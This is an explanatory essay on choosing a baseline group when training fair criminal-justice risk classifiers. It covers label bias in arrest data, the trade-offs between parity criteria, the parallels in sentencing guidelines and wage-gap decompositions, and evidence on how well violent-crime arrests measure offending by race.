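# Choosing the Training Baseline Group for a Fair Classifier: When Outcome Labels Are Fair Enough, and What Happens When They Are Not

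## Risk classifiers, outcome labels and the baseline group

Courts in the United States and elsewhere use risk classifiers, computer programs that use records of earlier cases to forecast what a person will do. One common use is at arraignment, the hearing that should follow within 48 hours of an arrest. An official reads out the charges, and a magistrate decides whether the arrested person goes home until the next court date, sometimes on bail, or waits in jail. The magistrate usually knows little beyond the charges, a criminal record and a few biographical facts. A classifier adds a forecast, for instance of whether police will arrest this person for a violent crime after release.

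The forecast comes from a statistical procedure that a developer has fitted to past cases. Each case has predictors, which are facts already known at the hearing, and an outcome label, which is the recorded result. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, used 21 predictors, mostly counts of prior arrests for serious crimes and of current charges, plus such things as age, gender and whether the person was on probation or parole. Their outcome label recorded whether police arrested the person for a violent crime within 21 months of release. The fitting procedure searches for combinations of predictor values that tend to go with one label or the other, and produces a rule that takes a new person's predictors and returns a probability of arrest.

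Someone still has to turn the probability into a forecast or a decision, usually by picking a threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives the threshold from costs and benefits. In its example, if preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining a person, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 50 percent.

Developers fit the classifier to one part of the records, the training data, and hold back another part, the test data. A flexible procedure can fit chance patterns in the training data, which inflates its performance on those cases. Its performance on the test data is a better guide to how it will do with the next person before the magistrate.

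A good score on the test data shows only that the classifier predicts the label well. The magistrate presumably cares about new offences, which are the true outcome, but the label records new arrests as a stand-in. As Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a person who reoffends without being caught is recorded as not having reoffended, and police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures. The probability that an offence leads to an arrest is the detection rate. If it differs between groups, the labels contain label bias, meaning error that falls more heavily on one group than on another. Suppose that 30 percent of each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. The labels will then show reoffending rates of 15 percent and 7.5 percent, so the first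 group will look twice as dangerous even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

The skew in real arrests varies with the type of crime and has to be measured, but Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They also note that people whom a magistrate detained had no chance to reoffend in the community, so nobody knows what their label would have been.

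### Reading a confusion table

A confusion table compares forecasts with labels in the test data. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 released people, all from one group, called group A.

| | Forecast: arrest | Forecast: no arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 120 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Not arrested | 160 (false positives) | 640 (true negatives) | 800 |
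| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group with the labelled outcome, here 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent. The rows show the error rates for people whose outcome is already known. Of the 800 people with no new arrest, the classifier wrongly flagged 160, a false positive rate of 20 percent. Of the 200 with a new arrest, it missed 80, a false negative rate of 40 percent.

Reading down the columns gives the forecasting error, the share of each type of forecast that turns out wrong. Forecasts of arrest are wrong 160 times in 280, or 57 percent, and forecasts of no arrest are wrong 80 times in 720, or 11 percent. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, argue that the columns matter far more for policy than the rows. A magistrate has the forecast but cannot know which row the person belongs to, because the outcome has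 not happened yet.

The cost ratio compares how serious the two kinds of mistake are. The table has 160 false positives and 80 false negatives, or two false alarms for each missed arrest, which amounts to treating a missed arrest as twice as serious as a false alarm. Officials can choose a ratio in advance, and the developer can then approximate it by giving some training cases more weight. Berk and colleagues aimed for 8 to 1. If nobody chooses, the procedure still produces a ratio, possibly one that no official would defend. The cost ratio also explains why the classifier can be preferable to a rule that forecasts "no arrest" for everybody, even though the classifier makes 240 mistakes and the rule would make only 200. The rule would miss all 200 arrests, and if each missed arrest counts as two false alarms, its weighted total is 400, compared with 320 for the classifier.

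Here, "positive" means an arrest, as it does in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2018). In the 2021 paper with the 21 predictors, a violent arrest is instead the "negative".

### Parity between groups

To test whether a classifier is fair to different groups, researchers generally build one such table for each group and compare the tables. They disagree about which numbers should match.

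Prediction parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal shares of each group to receive each forecast. If 28 percent of group A get a forecast of arrest, so should 28 percent of group B. Checking this takes no outcome labels at all, which matters a good deal when the labels are in doubt. Classification parity requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Forecasting accuracy parity requires a given forecast to be wrong equally often in each group. (Chouldechova uses the confusingly similar name "predictive parity" for the version that looks only at high-risk forecasts.)

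Predicted probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the labelled outcome occurs within each group. For example, among people in each group who receive a probability of 30 percent, about 30 percent should go on to have the outcome. A calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it, but it can still ignore relevant facts. In an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, a bank scores loan applicants by neighbourhood alone. If Black and White residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

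The conflict between these criteria became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, in Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high-risk as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Both claims were true of the data, in which the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants.

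If two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated within each group cannot also give both groups the same average score among people with the outcome and the same average among people without it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Chouldechova found the same conflict in yes-or-no forecasts. Under the same conditions, if high-risk forecasts are right equally often in both groups, the groups must have different false positive rates or different false negative rates.

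The reason is arithmetic. Write *p* for the base rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the share of arrest forecasts that prove right. In any confusion table,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For group A this gives 0.25 × 1.33 × 0.6, which is the 20 percent in the table. If group B has a base rate of 40 percent and the same PPV and false negative rate, the first factor rises to 0.67 and the false positive rate rises to 53 percent, so more than half of the people in group B with no new arrest would have received a forecast of arrest, compared with a fifth in group A. If both error rates instead stay at group A's levels, an arrest forecast is wrong 33 percent of the time in group B and 57 percent of the time in group A. Prediction parity fails too, because 36 percent of group B get that forecast, compared with 28 percent of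 group A.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, so settling for near-equality does not help much. One way around the result is to change what each criterion applies to. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a method by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that requires the scores to be calibrated, but requires equal error rates only for the yes-or-no forecasts made from them. The basic conflict remains, however, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that it affects every pairing of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration.

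All of these calculations use labels. The base rates of 20 and 40 percent are rates of recorded arrest, so if detection rates differ between the groups, some of the gap may come from policing. The same incompatibility would arise for the two groups that reoffended equally often but had labelled reoffending rates of 15 and 7.5 percent. A developer who equalised error rates across those two groups would be measuring the errors against faulty labels.

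### Training on a baseline group

In pooled training, the usual practice, the developer fits one classifier to the records of all groups, builds a confusion table for each group, and applies a correction if the tables differ too much. Berk, Heidari and colleagues sort the corrections by when they happen. Some change the data before fitting, for example by reweighting cases until the groups have the same base rate. Others add a penalty or constraint during fitting, which reduces accuracy somewhat to make the groups more equal. Others are applied after fitting and switch some of the classifier's forecasts at random until the error rates match. The corrections they reviewed don't specify whose treatment the groups should converge on, and a correction can leave everybody equally worse off. Most also treat the recorded labels as true when counting errors.

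Berk and his co-authors instead proposed that the developer first pick a baseline group and train the classifier only on that group's predictors and labels. The baseline group's treatment becomes the standard for everyone. The developer then runs everyone else's predictors through the same classifier, as if they were members of the baseline group. Berk and Elzarka used White offenders as the baseline group and sought the same treatment for Black offenders. Berk and colleagues added a step that adjusts the predictors of Black offenders, whose recorded histories may differ for reasons that include policing.

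Under pooled training, over-recorded arrests in a disadvantaged group can affect the rule even if the developer leaves group membership out of the predictors, because other predictors (a postal code, a count of minor arrests) are partial proxies for it. Baseline training excludes those labels. Everyone in the training data belongs to the same group, so the procedure can't learn differences between groups. The developer therefore needs fair labels only for the baseline group.

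Training a classifier only on the baseline group can make it less accurate for other groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that if group membership adds nothing to the prediction, a developer could in theory build an accurate classifier from one group's records, given enough of them, because the relation between predictors and risk would be the same in every group. Representative data matter most when membership does add something. There is therefore a real case for pooling records across groups when people of the same age with the same criminal record have different risks of offending in different groups.

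Technically, any set of people can serve as the baseline, including several groups together. But Berk and colleagues say the outcome used for training "should be accepted as reasonably fair", or the classifier will build in unacceptable unfairness. They add that this concern applies even if the justice system treated only some of the training cases unfairly.

That condition is important but vague. It leaves open who has to accept the labels as fair, how much label bias is still reasonable, and whether "fair" means accurate. Suppose that police tend to overlook offences by members of an advantaged group. Arrest labels for that group will understate its offending, and a classifier fitted to them will probably forecast too little risk for everyone. Someone who wants equal treatment might accept that, because everyone now gets the leniency that one group already had. Someone who wants to know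 who is likely to commit a violent crime would call the labels bad. A developer who wants to use a baseline group therefore has to decide what evidence would show that a particular group's outcome labels are fair enough to set the standard for everyone, and what to do if no group's labels are.

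## Why equal treatment still requires choosing a baseline

Taking race out of the records and applying one rule to everybody does not free a developer from choosing a baseline group. Fisher and Kadane (1983) explained why in *Empirically Based Sentencing Guidelines and Ethical Considerations*. They were writing about sentencing guidelines that statisticians derive from past sentences, an idea that grew out of the US Parole Board's effort to describe the rules it had been following implicitly. A classifier that learns from past cases has the same problem as these guidelines.

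In a hypothetical court system that has never discriminated, statisticians fit an equation to past sentences, using legitimate factors such as the seriousness of the offence, to get the average sentence for each sort of case. Individual judges' sentences vary around that average. Guidelines can reduce the variation by making judges explain in writing any sentence that is too far from the average. Somebody still has to decide how far is too far, and whether harsh departures need a stronger justification than lenient ones. The average itself is acceptable because the judges are assumed to have been right on the whole.

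Now suppose that race affected sentences too. The equation becomes

S = *c* + *a*R + *b*I + error,

where S is the sentence, R is a legitimate factor such as prior record, and I is 0 for a Black defendant and 1 for a White one. The statistician estimates *c*, *a* and *b* from past cases. In an invented example, let R be the number of prior convictions and let the estimate be S = 24 + 6R − 8I months. A Black defendant with two prior convictions used to get 36 months on average, and a White defendant with the same record got 28.

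To remove race, the statistician keeps the estimated equation but puts in one value, I′, for every future defendant:

S* = *c* + *a*R + *b*I′.

With I′ = 0, everyone with two convictions gets 36 months, as Black defendants did. With I′ = 1, everyone gets 28 months, as White defendants did, and with I′ = ½, everyone gets the average, 32. All three guidelines are neutral, in the sense that two people with the same record get the same sentence whatever their race. The regression compares people of the same race, so it shows that each conviction added 6 months, but it can't show which starting level is right. I′ can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, I′ = 1.5 gives 24 months, which is more lenient than the courts were with either group, but Fisher and Kadane note that this departs from the premise that past practice is an acceptable guide.

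If the courts also considered another irrelevant factor, someone has to choose a value for that too. The example assumes that race shifted every sentence by the same 8 months. If courts instead weighed prior convictions differently for Black and White defendants, each group needs its own equation, and the choice of I′ can affect how much a prior conviction counts as well as the starting level. Setting I′ = 1 then means using the White defendants' equation for everyone, which is what training on a baseline group does.

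Sentencing is an imperfect parallel for risk classification. A court decides the sentence, so if R covers everything that ought to matter, all 8 months are unfair treatment. With a risk classifier, some of the difference between groups may reflect real behaviour. If it does, using a single I′ reduces accuracy, just as training on one group can.

### Leaving race out of the equation

Deleting I and regressing S on R alone looks like the obvious way to ignore race. The trouble is that the coefficient on R then absorbs part of the effect of race. It becomes

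*a* + *bd*, where *d* = Cov(R, I) / Var(R).

Here *d* is the slope from a regression of I on R, which measures how closely prior record tracks race. Suppose that half of the defendants are Black, that Black defendants average three prior convictions and White defendants one, and that the variance within each group is 1. Then the covariance of I and R is −0.5, the overall variance of R is 2, and *d* is −0.25. The coefficient on prior convictions becomes 6 + (−8)(−0.25) = 8, and the fitted equation is S = 16 + 8R.

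Each conviction now adds 8 months to the sentence instead of 6. The extra 2 months are the part of the old race penalty that now falls on people with long records. Under past practice, the average Black defendant got 42 months and the average White defendant got 22. Prior record accounted for 12 months of that 20-month gap, and race for the other 8. Under the new equation, they get 40 and 24, a gap of 16 months. Deleting race therefore removed only half of its 8-month effect on the gap.

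Deleting race has the same effect as setting I′ to 1 − R/4, because 16 + 8R equals 24 + 6R − 8(1 − R/4). This makes I′ equal to 1 for people with no convictions and 0 for people with four. The guideline gives the first group the sentence that White defendants used to get, and the second group the sentence that Black defendants used to get. The statistician has therefore still chosen a baseline, and a strange one, because it changes with the number of convictions. Fisher and Kadane add that choosing the I′ that best fits past sentences by computer leads to the same equation, because the constant absorbs whatever I′ contributes.

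Another apparently neutral option is to choose I′ so that the average sentence stays the same. In this linear model, that makes I′ equal to the White share of past defendants. Two convictions then bring 32 months if half of those defendants were White, 34.4 months if a fifth were, and 29.6 months if four fifths were. Two counties whose judges had behaved identically would get different guidelines because their defendants had a different racial mix. Fisher and Kadane note that keeping the average builds in a judgment that it was "right". An official might still have a policy reason to keep it, such as full prisons.

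They called such guidelines "a species of computer-driven conservatism" and preferred Minnesota's approach, which derived guidelines from ethical principles. They also doubted that anyone could specify the equation well enough to keep racial bias from returning. Their objections apply only partly to risk classifiers. A legislature can decide what a burglary deserves without looking at past sentences, but nobody can work out from principles how likely a person is to reoffend. A developer of a risk classifier needs the records and therefore has to choose I′.

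### The same choice in measuring pay discrimination

Economists had already met this problem in studies of pay. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a way to split the average pay gap between two groups into a part that differences in qualifications explain and an unexplained part, which people often read as discrimination. (The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had used the same idea in 1955.) The split depends on what a fair employer would pay for each qualification. If β*m* and β*f* are the rates at which employers now reward men's and women's qualifications, X*m* and X*f* are the groups' average qualifications, and β* is the fair rate, then

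gap = (X*m* − X*f*)β* + X*m*(β*m* − β*) + X*f*(β* − β*f*).

The first term is the explained part. The others are the amounts by which employers overpay men and underpay women. Nobody observes β*, so the analyst has to assume it. Oaxaca's original paper considered the men's rate and the women's rate, and Cordelia Reimers later averaged the two. *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* (Cotton, 1988) weighted the rates by each group's share of the workforce. David Neumark took the rate from a pooled regression that leaves out sex. *On Discrimination and the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1994) compared four methods that assume different fair pay structures. Oaxaca (2009) noted in his lecture notes, *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, that the number of possible choices is infinite.

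Suppose men earn $10 an hour plus $2 for each year of experience, and women earn $10 an hour plus $1 for each year. Men average six years of experience and women four, so men earn an average of $22 an hour and women $14, a gap of $8. Men are 60 percent of the workforce, and experience has a standard deviation of two years within each group.

| Assumed fair pay per year of experience | Explained | Unexplained |
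|---|---|---|
| Men's rate, $2.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Women's rate, $1.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Half of each (Reimers), $1.50 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Workforce shares (Cotton), $1.60 | $3.20 | $4.80 |
| Pooled regression without sex (Neumark), $2.06 | $4.13 | $3.87 |

The gap is $8 in every row, but the unexplained part ranges from $3.87 to $6. The pooled rate is higher than what employers pay either group for a year of experience because, as in the sentencing problem, the regression omits sex and so attributes some of the advantage of being a man to experience.

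The choice of baseline can matter just as much in real data. Cotton studied 21,341 White men and 2,785 Black men from the 1980 US census, who earned an average of $7.48 and $6.04 an hour, respectively. The share of the pay gap (in logarithms) that counted as discrimination was 95 percent with Black men's pay structure as the norm and 48.5 percent with White men's. Cotton's own norm was a weighted average of the two, about nine tenths White and one tenth Black. Under it, discrimination made up 51 percent of the gap, with 22.5 points from overpayment of White men and 28.4 points from underpayment of Black men.

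Cotton had an argument for picking something in between. If the Black pay structure were the fair one, ending discrimination would cut White men's pay and do nothing for Black men, who would have no economic reason to want it. If the White structure were the fair one, White men would have no reason to object. Cotton thought that neither was realistic, because the underpayment of one group subsidises the overpayment of the other. That is a claim about how labour markets work, and Cotton also had to assume that the total wage bill would stay the same. Another economist with a different theory could reasonably choose different weights. (Averages are also available for whole records instead of pay rates, since optimal transport can move each group's data to a midpoint between them.)

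*Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) places all of these proposals in one family. Each assumes that fair pay for someone with qualifications X is a weighted average of what the two groups would get, with weight *w*(X) on the advantaged group. Constant weights of 1, 0 and ½ correspond to the three values of I′ in the sentencing example. For the pooled regression, *w*(X) is the probability that a person with those qualifications belongs to the advantaged group, which is why the baseline changed with prior record when the statistician deleted race.

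Flachaire and Picard show that if the unfair gap is the same size for everyone, the pooled method multiplies it by 1 − R²*D*, where R²*D* measures how well the other variables predict group membership. In the sentencing example, R²*D* is 0.5, so the 8-month race effect shrinks to 4 months. They warn against adding variables that predict the group but have nothing to do with the outcome. If women tend to have longer hair, adding hair length to a pay regression pushes the unexplained gap towards zero without making pay fairer. A developer who drops race from a classifier but keeps many close proxies for it should expect something similar.

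Flachaire and Picard nonetheless defend the pooled method against economists who call it biased. They argue that it correctly estimates a different quantity, and that it doesn't always shrink the unexplained gap when the unfair gap varies from person to person. In one of their constructed cases, the unexplained gap is 0.2 with either group as the reference and 0.344 with the pooled reference. They also point to Neumark's theory, in which employers both favour men and discriminate against women, and fair pay in each type of job depends on its mix of men and women. This defence is reasonable for wages, but it doesn't help much with sentences or arrests, because no market pulls them towards a fair level between the two groups.

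The choice of reference can even reverse a conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, examined deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one subset of patients, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in the patients' condition at admission raised men's risk by 2.1 points. With men as the reference, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, although that figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets, switching the reference changed the sign of either the explained or the unexplained part of the gap in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained transformer. Most of these reversals could have been noise (only 2 and 19, respectively, were significant at the 5 percent level), but the results suggest that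 more flexible models may not solve the problem. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting the results for both references, which is good advice for an analyst, but a court can't use both because it has to give each defendant one sentence.

### How recent work picks its reference

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) argues for an advantaged-group baseline. The audit changes an applicant's protected attributes, such as sex and race, to those of the privileged group, scores the applicant again with the same software, and records the difference in score. Barach rejects the population mean as a baseline, arguing that a decision that made no use of protected attributes could still show a difference simply because the applicant isn't average.

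That argument is wrong, as Barach's own formula shows. For a linear scorer, the difference is the sum over protected attributes of *w*(*x* − β), where *w* is the attribute's weight, *x* the applicant's value and β the baseline. If the scorer uses no protected attributes, every *w* is zero and so is the difference, whatever the baseline. The same holds for non-linear scorers, because changing an input the scorer doesn't use can't change the score.

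The choice of baseline affects who counts as a victim of bias. Suppose that being a woman lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, half of the applicants are women, and the pass mark is 50. With men as the baseline, every woman has a difference of −10 and every man 0. With the mean as the baseline, the differences are −5 and +5. The gap between the groups is 10 points either way. But a woman who scored 43 would have scored 53 with men as the baseline, so the audit would count her as wrongly rejected. With the mean as the baseline, she would have scored 48 and still failed. A man who scored 52 passes under the male baseline but drops to 47 under the mean, so the audit would count him as having benefited from bias. There are decent reasons to prefer the advantaged baseline here, since a rejected woman is likely to ask whether she would have passed as a man, and no real applicant has an average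 sex. But these are reasons for caring about one complaint more than another.

Barach's results also suggest that the advantaged value of an attribute can be hard to identify. In a test on census data, with high income standing in for passing the screening, 8.0 percent of decisions changed at the baseline, but only 0.90 percent were rejections that became acceptances. All of the changes should have been in that direction, because in the type of model Barach used, moving everyone to the better-scoring value of every attribute can't lower anyone's score. The explanation may be age, since Barach treats people over forty as disadvantaged because employment law protects them, but in income data older workers often do better than younger ones. In a second test, on COMPAS data with race as the only protected attribute, nearly all of the changes were in the expected direction.

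Changing the protected attributes leaves the other differences between the groups in place. After Barach corrected every flagged decision in the census test, women's selection rate rose from 8 percent to 45 percent of the men's rate. It remained well short of parity because education and working hours also differed. Likewise, at any fixed I′ in the sentencing example, the average Black defendant gets 12 more months than the average White defendant because of two extra convictions. Whether that gap is fair depends on whether the convictions reflect fair treatment.

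Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) give much less argument for their choice of reference group in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*. They predicted which of 67,901 high-risk patients would develop end-stage kidney disease. They trained the classifier on all groups together, left race out of the predictors, and penalised it if it found a smaller share of the true cases among Black, Asian or Hispanic non-white patients than among White patients, the reference group. They describe this group as "pre-specified to be an appropriate comparison". Specifying it in advance stops researchers from picking whichever reference gives the best result, but it doesn't explain why that group's treatment is good enough. Without any penalty, the classifier found only 38 percent of the White patients who went on to develop the disease. A group that reached parity with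 them would still have about six in ten of its cases missed.

### Equality at a worse level

One method that Nakamoto and colleagues used for comparison eliminated the measured disparity for all three groups by reducing the share of cases it found from 38 to 14 percent overall. Its accuracy still rose from 95 to 96 percent because few patients develop the disease. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-off groups down. It can happen because most parity criteria require two numbers to match without specifying what the numbers should be. For example, a classifier satisfies prediction parity whether it gives the favourable decision to everyone or to nobody.

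Developers usually choose the most accurate classifier that meets the parity criterion. To meet it with the least loss of accuracy, they change the decisions the classifier is least certain about in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a cancer screening programme whose developers have already improved detection among Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. The developers then close the remaining gap between the groups by relabelling some high-risk White patients as low-risk. Those patients lose follow-up care, with no benefit to Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum instead, such as a share of cancers that the programme must find in every group.

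Their objection is to losses that help nobody, so it doesn't apply to Cotton's model, where the wage bill is fixed and one group must lose for another to gain. The objection applies to the sentencing guideline with I′ = 0. Everyone with two convictions gets 36 months, so White defendants serve 8 months more than before, and no Black defendant serves less. A test that checks only whether equal records get equal sentences would pass both this guideline and the one with I′ = 1.

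People will disagree about whether it is worse for pretrial release rules to be too lenient or too harsh, since a lenient rule spares some people jail and may expose others to crime, and the law may rule out some options. That makes it more important to publish the baseline along with the parity figures. Both sentencing guidelines reduce the racial gap to zero, but only one gives everyone the sentence that Black defendants used to get. Naming the baseline gives people something specific to object to.

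## How well arrests measure offending in different groups

Berk and colleagues trained their classifier on arrests for violent crime, and a developer who follows their method uses one group's arrests as the standard for every group. Whether that is fair depends on how often that group's offences lead to arrest, and on whether the same offences would have led to arrest in other groups. The answer varies by offence, partly because police learn about assaults and marijuana possession differently.

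### From an offence to a label

Suppose one man punches another outside a bar. Before this can become an outcome label, somebody has to tell the police, or an officer has to see it. The police have to record it as a crime, identify the attacker and find enough evidence. An officer then has to arrest him instead of issuing a fine or letting him go with a warning. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a funnel because cases drop out at every step.

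The steps can push the detection rate in opposite directions. Patrols and discretionary stops raise it for people who live where police concentrate, especially for offences with no victim to report them. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a Seattle study in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. They also cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

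For offences with a victim, the detection rate may well be lower in a disadvantaged area. Witnesses who distrust the police, or fear retaliation, may not help them. Police departments may also put less effort into crimes against Black victims. Most violence happens between people of the same race, so this neglect would spare Black offenders some arrests at the expense of Black victims. There is partial support for this in *Does a Victim’s Race Influence Violent Crime Arrest?*, which found that police were less likely to clear non-lethal violent crimes against Black victims than against White victims, but more likely to clear homicides. (To clear a crime usually means to arrest someone for it.)

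Discretion also matters after the police have found a suspect. *Ethnic Disparities in Police Diversion and Criminalisation for Drug Possession in England* examined 32,758 incidents of suspected possession. Police were less likely to offer diversion, an alternative to prosecution, to Black suspects than to White suspects, and more likely to offer it to Asian suspects. The comparison begins after police have stopped someone, so any difference in whom they stop would be additional.

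The detection rate is the product of the chances at each step. If victims report 60 percent of assaults in one neighbourhood, and police make an arrest in 30 percent of the reported cases, the detection rate is 18 percent. If victims in another neighbourhood report 40 percent and police make an arrest in 60 percent of those cases, it is 24 percent. A study of only reported crimes would greatly exaggerate the difference, because it would compare 30 percent with 60 percent.

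The label also depends on how often a person offends, because a single arrest during the follow-up period is enough. If each of *n* offences carries the same independent chance *d* of an arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

Raising *d*, the chance of arrest per offence, from 10 to 20 percent doubles the chance of a positive label for someone who commits one offence, and raises it from 41 to 67 percent for someone who commits five. Most studies estimate *d*, so their figures don't directly measure errors in the labels.

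### Arrests for violent crime

Developers often use arrests for violent crimes as the label because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, people believe these are less prone to measurement error than arrests for minor crimes. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for serious assault than for drug possession. The main statistical evidence comes from victims, who can often describe attackers the police never caught.

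Beck and Blumstein (2017), in *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons*, used the 2010 National Crime Victimization Survey, which interviews people in more than 70,000 US households about crimes against them, including those they didn't report to the police. Victims described 33.0 percent of violent offenders as Black, and 31.9 percent of adults arrested for such crimes were Black. Beck and Blumstein concluded that arrests are a good indicator of who takes part in non-fatal violent crime.

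They compared the two shares by dividing one by the other, but this makes detection rates look more alike than they are. If Black people make up a share O of offenders and A of arrestees, their detection rate relative to everyone else's is

[A / (1 − A)] / [O / (1 − O)].

The last column below applies this formula to Beck and Blumstein's figures.

| Offence | Black share of offenders | Black share of arrestees | Relative detection rate |
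|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 27.5% | 30.2% | 1.14 |
| Aggravated assault | 32.5% | 32.4% | 1.00 |
| Robbery | 53.8% | 51.5% | 0.91 |
| Rape and sexual assault | 33.8% | 30.7% | 0.87 |

The differences go both ways and some may be noise, so this is still decent evidence that violent arrests are close to unbiased between Black people and others nationally. It doesn't show that they are unbiased in any particular place or for any particular kind of offender.

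Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, looked at individual crimes instead. They used the FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police agencies record the details of each crime they know about, including any arrest. They calculated how often police arrested the offender in almost 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

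| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested in every category, although most people worry about the opposite. Much of this gap is due to geography. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders there were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54 percent of simple assaults, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but combining the two areas produces a racial gap of 15 points. Detroit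 had a similar effect on Michigan's figures. In South Carolina, however, the gap was large both in the main cities and outside them.

If Tennessee trains a classifier on arrests from the whole state, the labels will make people in Memphis look less violent than people in Nashville who behave the same way. Most of the Black offenders in the state's simple assault data were in Memphis, so the labels will also understate offending by Black people relative to offending by White people, even if no officer in either city considers race.

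Fogliato and colleagues also used regressions to compare similar crimes, controlling for factors such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. For robbery, the odds of an arrest were about 27 percent higher if the offender was White. For assaults the difference was only 3 or 4 percent, and for rape and murder it wasn't statistically significant. When they tested the regressions by giving more weight to different kinds of incident, the estimates changed in size and sometimes in direction. For example, in rapes and simple assaults with Black victims, White offenders appeared less likely to be arrested. They conclude that no single figure captures the effect of an offender's race. They also cite Lantz and Wenger, who found that when Black and White offenders committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. That comparison holds the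 victim, the place and the police department constant, so it is probably better evidence about how officers treat suspects, but it covers an unusual set of crimes.

Crimes by Black offenders probably reach the police more often, which would explain how police can arrest a smaller share of Black offenders while the racial mix of arrestees roughly matches what victims report. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black, which would be surprising if distrust of the police were the main influence on reporting. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) allows a rough check because it separates offenders in reported incidents from offenders in all incidents. Unlike the earlier figures, these count Hispanic people separately.

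| Share of each total, 2018 | All offenders | Offenders in reported incidents | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fatal violent crime: Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Non-fatal violent crime: White | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Excluding simple assault: Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| Excluding simple assault: White | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |

In the first two rows, the ratio of Black to White offenders is about 30 percent higher among reported incidents than among all incidents, and it barely changes between reported incidents and arrests. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a Black offender was 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as a White offender, and that the whole difference arose before the police decided whether to make an arrest. Without simple assault, the ratio is again higher among reported incidents, by 28 percent, but it then falls by 11 percent between reported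 incidents and arrests, so a Black offender was 1.14 times as likely to be arrested.

These multiples are uncertain. Beck found no statistically significant difference between the Black shares of offenders and arrestees in either category. The White share of arrestees was significantly below the White share of offenders only when simple assault was included. Still, the figures suggest that the two halves of the chain partly offset each other, so a study of only one half would mislead a developer about the labels. They also suggest that arrests for simple assault are worse labels than arrests for the more serious crimes.

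The comparison is much less reassuring for Hispanic people. They made up 21.4 percent of arrests for serious non-fatal violence in 2018 but only 12.0 percent of the offenders in incidents that victims had reported. Some of that difference may arise because victims couldn't say whether the offender was Hispanic in 9 percent of incidents with a single offender and 12 percent of those with several. The incident data can't clarify the comparison because they mostly count Hispanic people as White.

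The incident data have other gaps. They cover only crimes that police know about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations. Some agencies may leave out incidents that ended without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. Police descriptions and arrests can also be wrong. As late as 2021, the system covered less than 30 percent of the population in California, Florida and New York. Because the records don't identify offenders, researchers can't use them to count how many crimes a person committed before an arrest.

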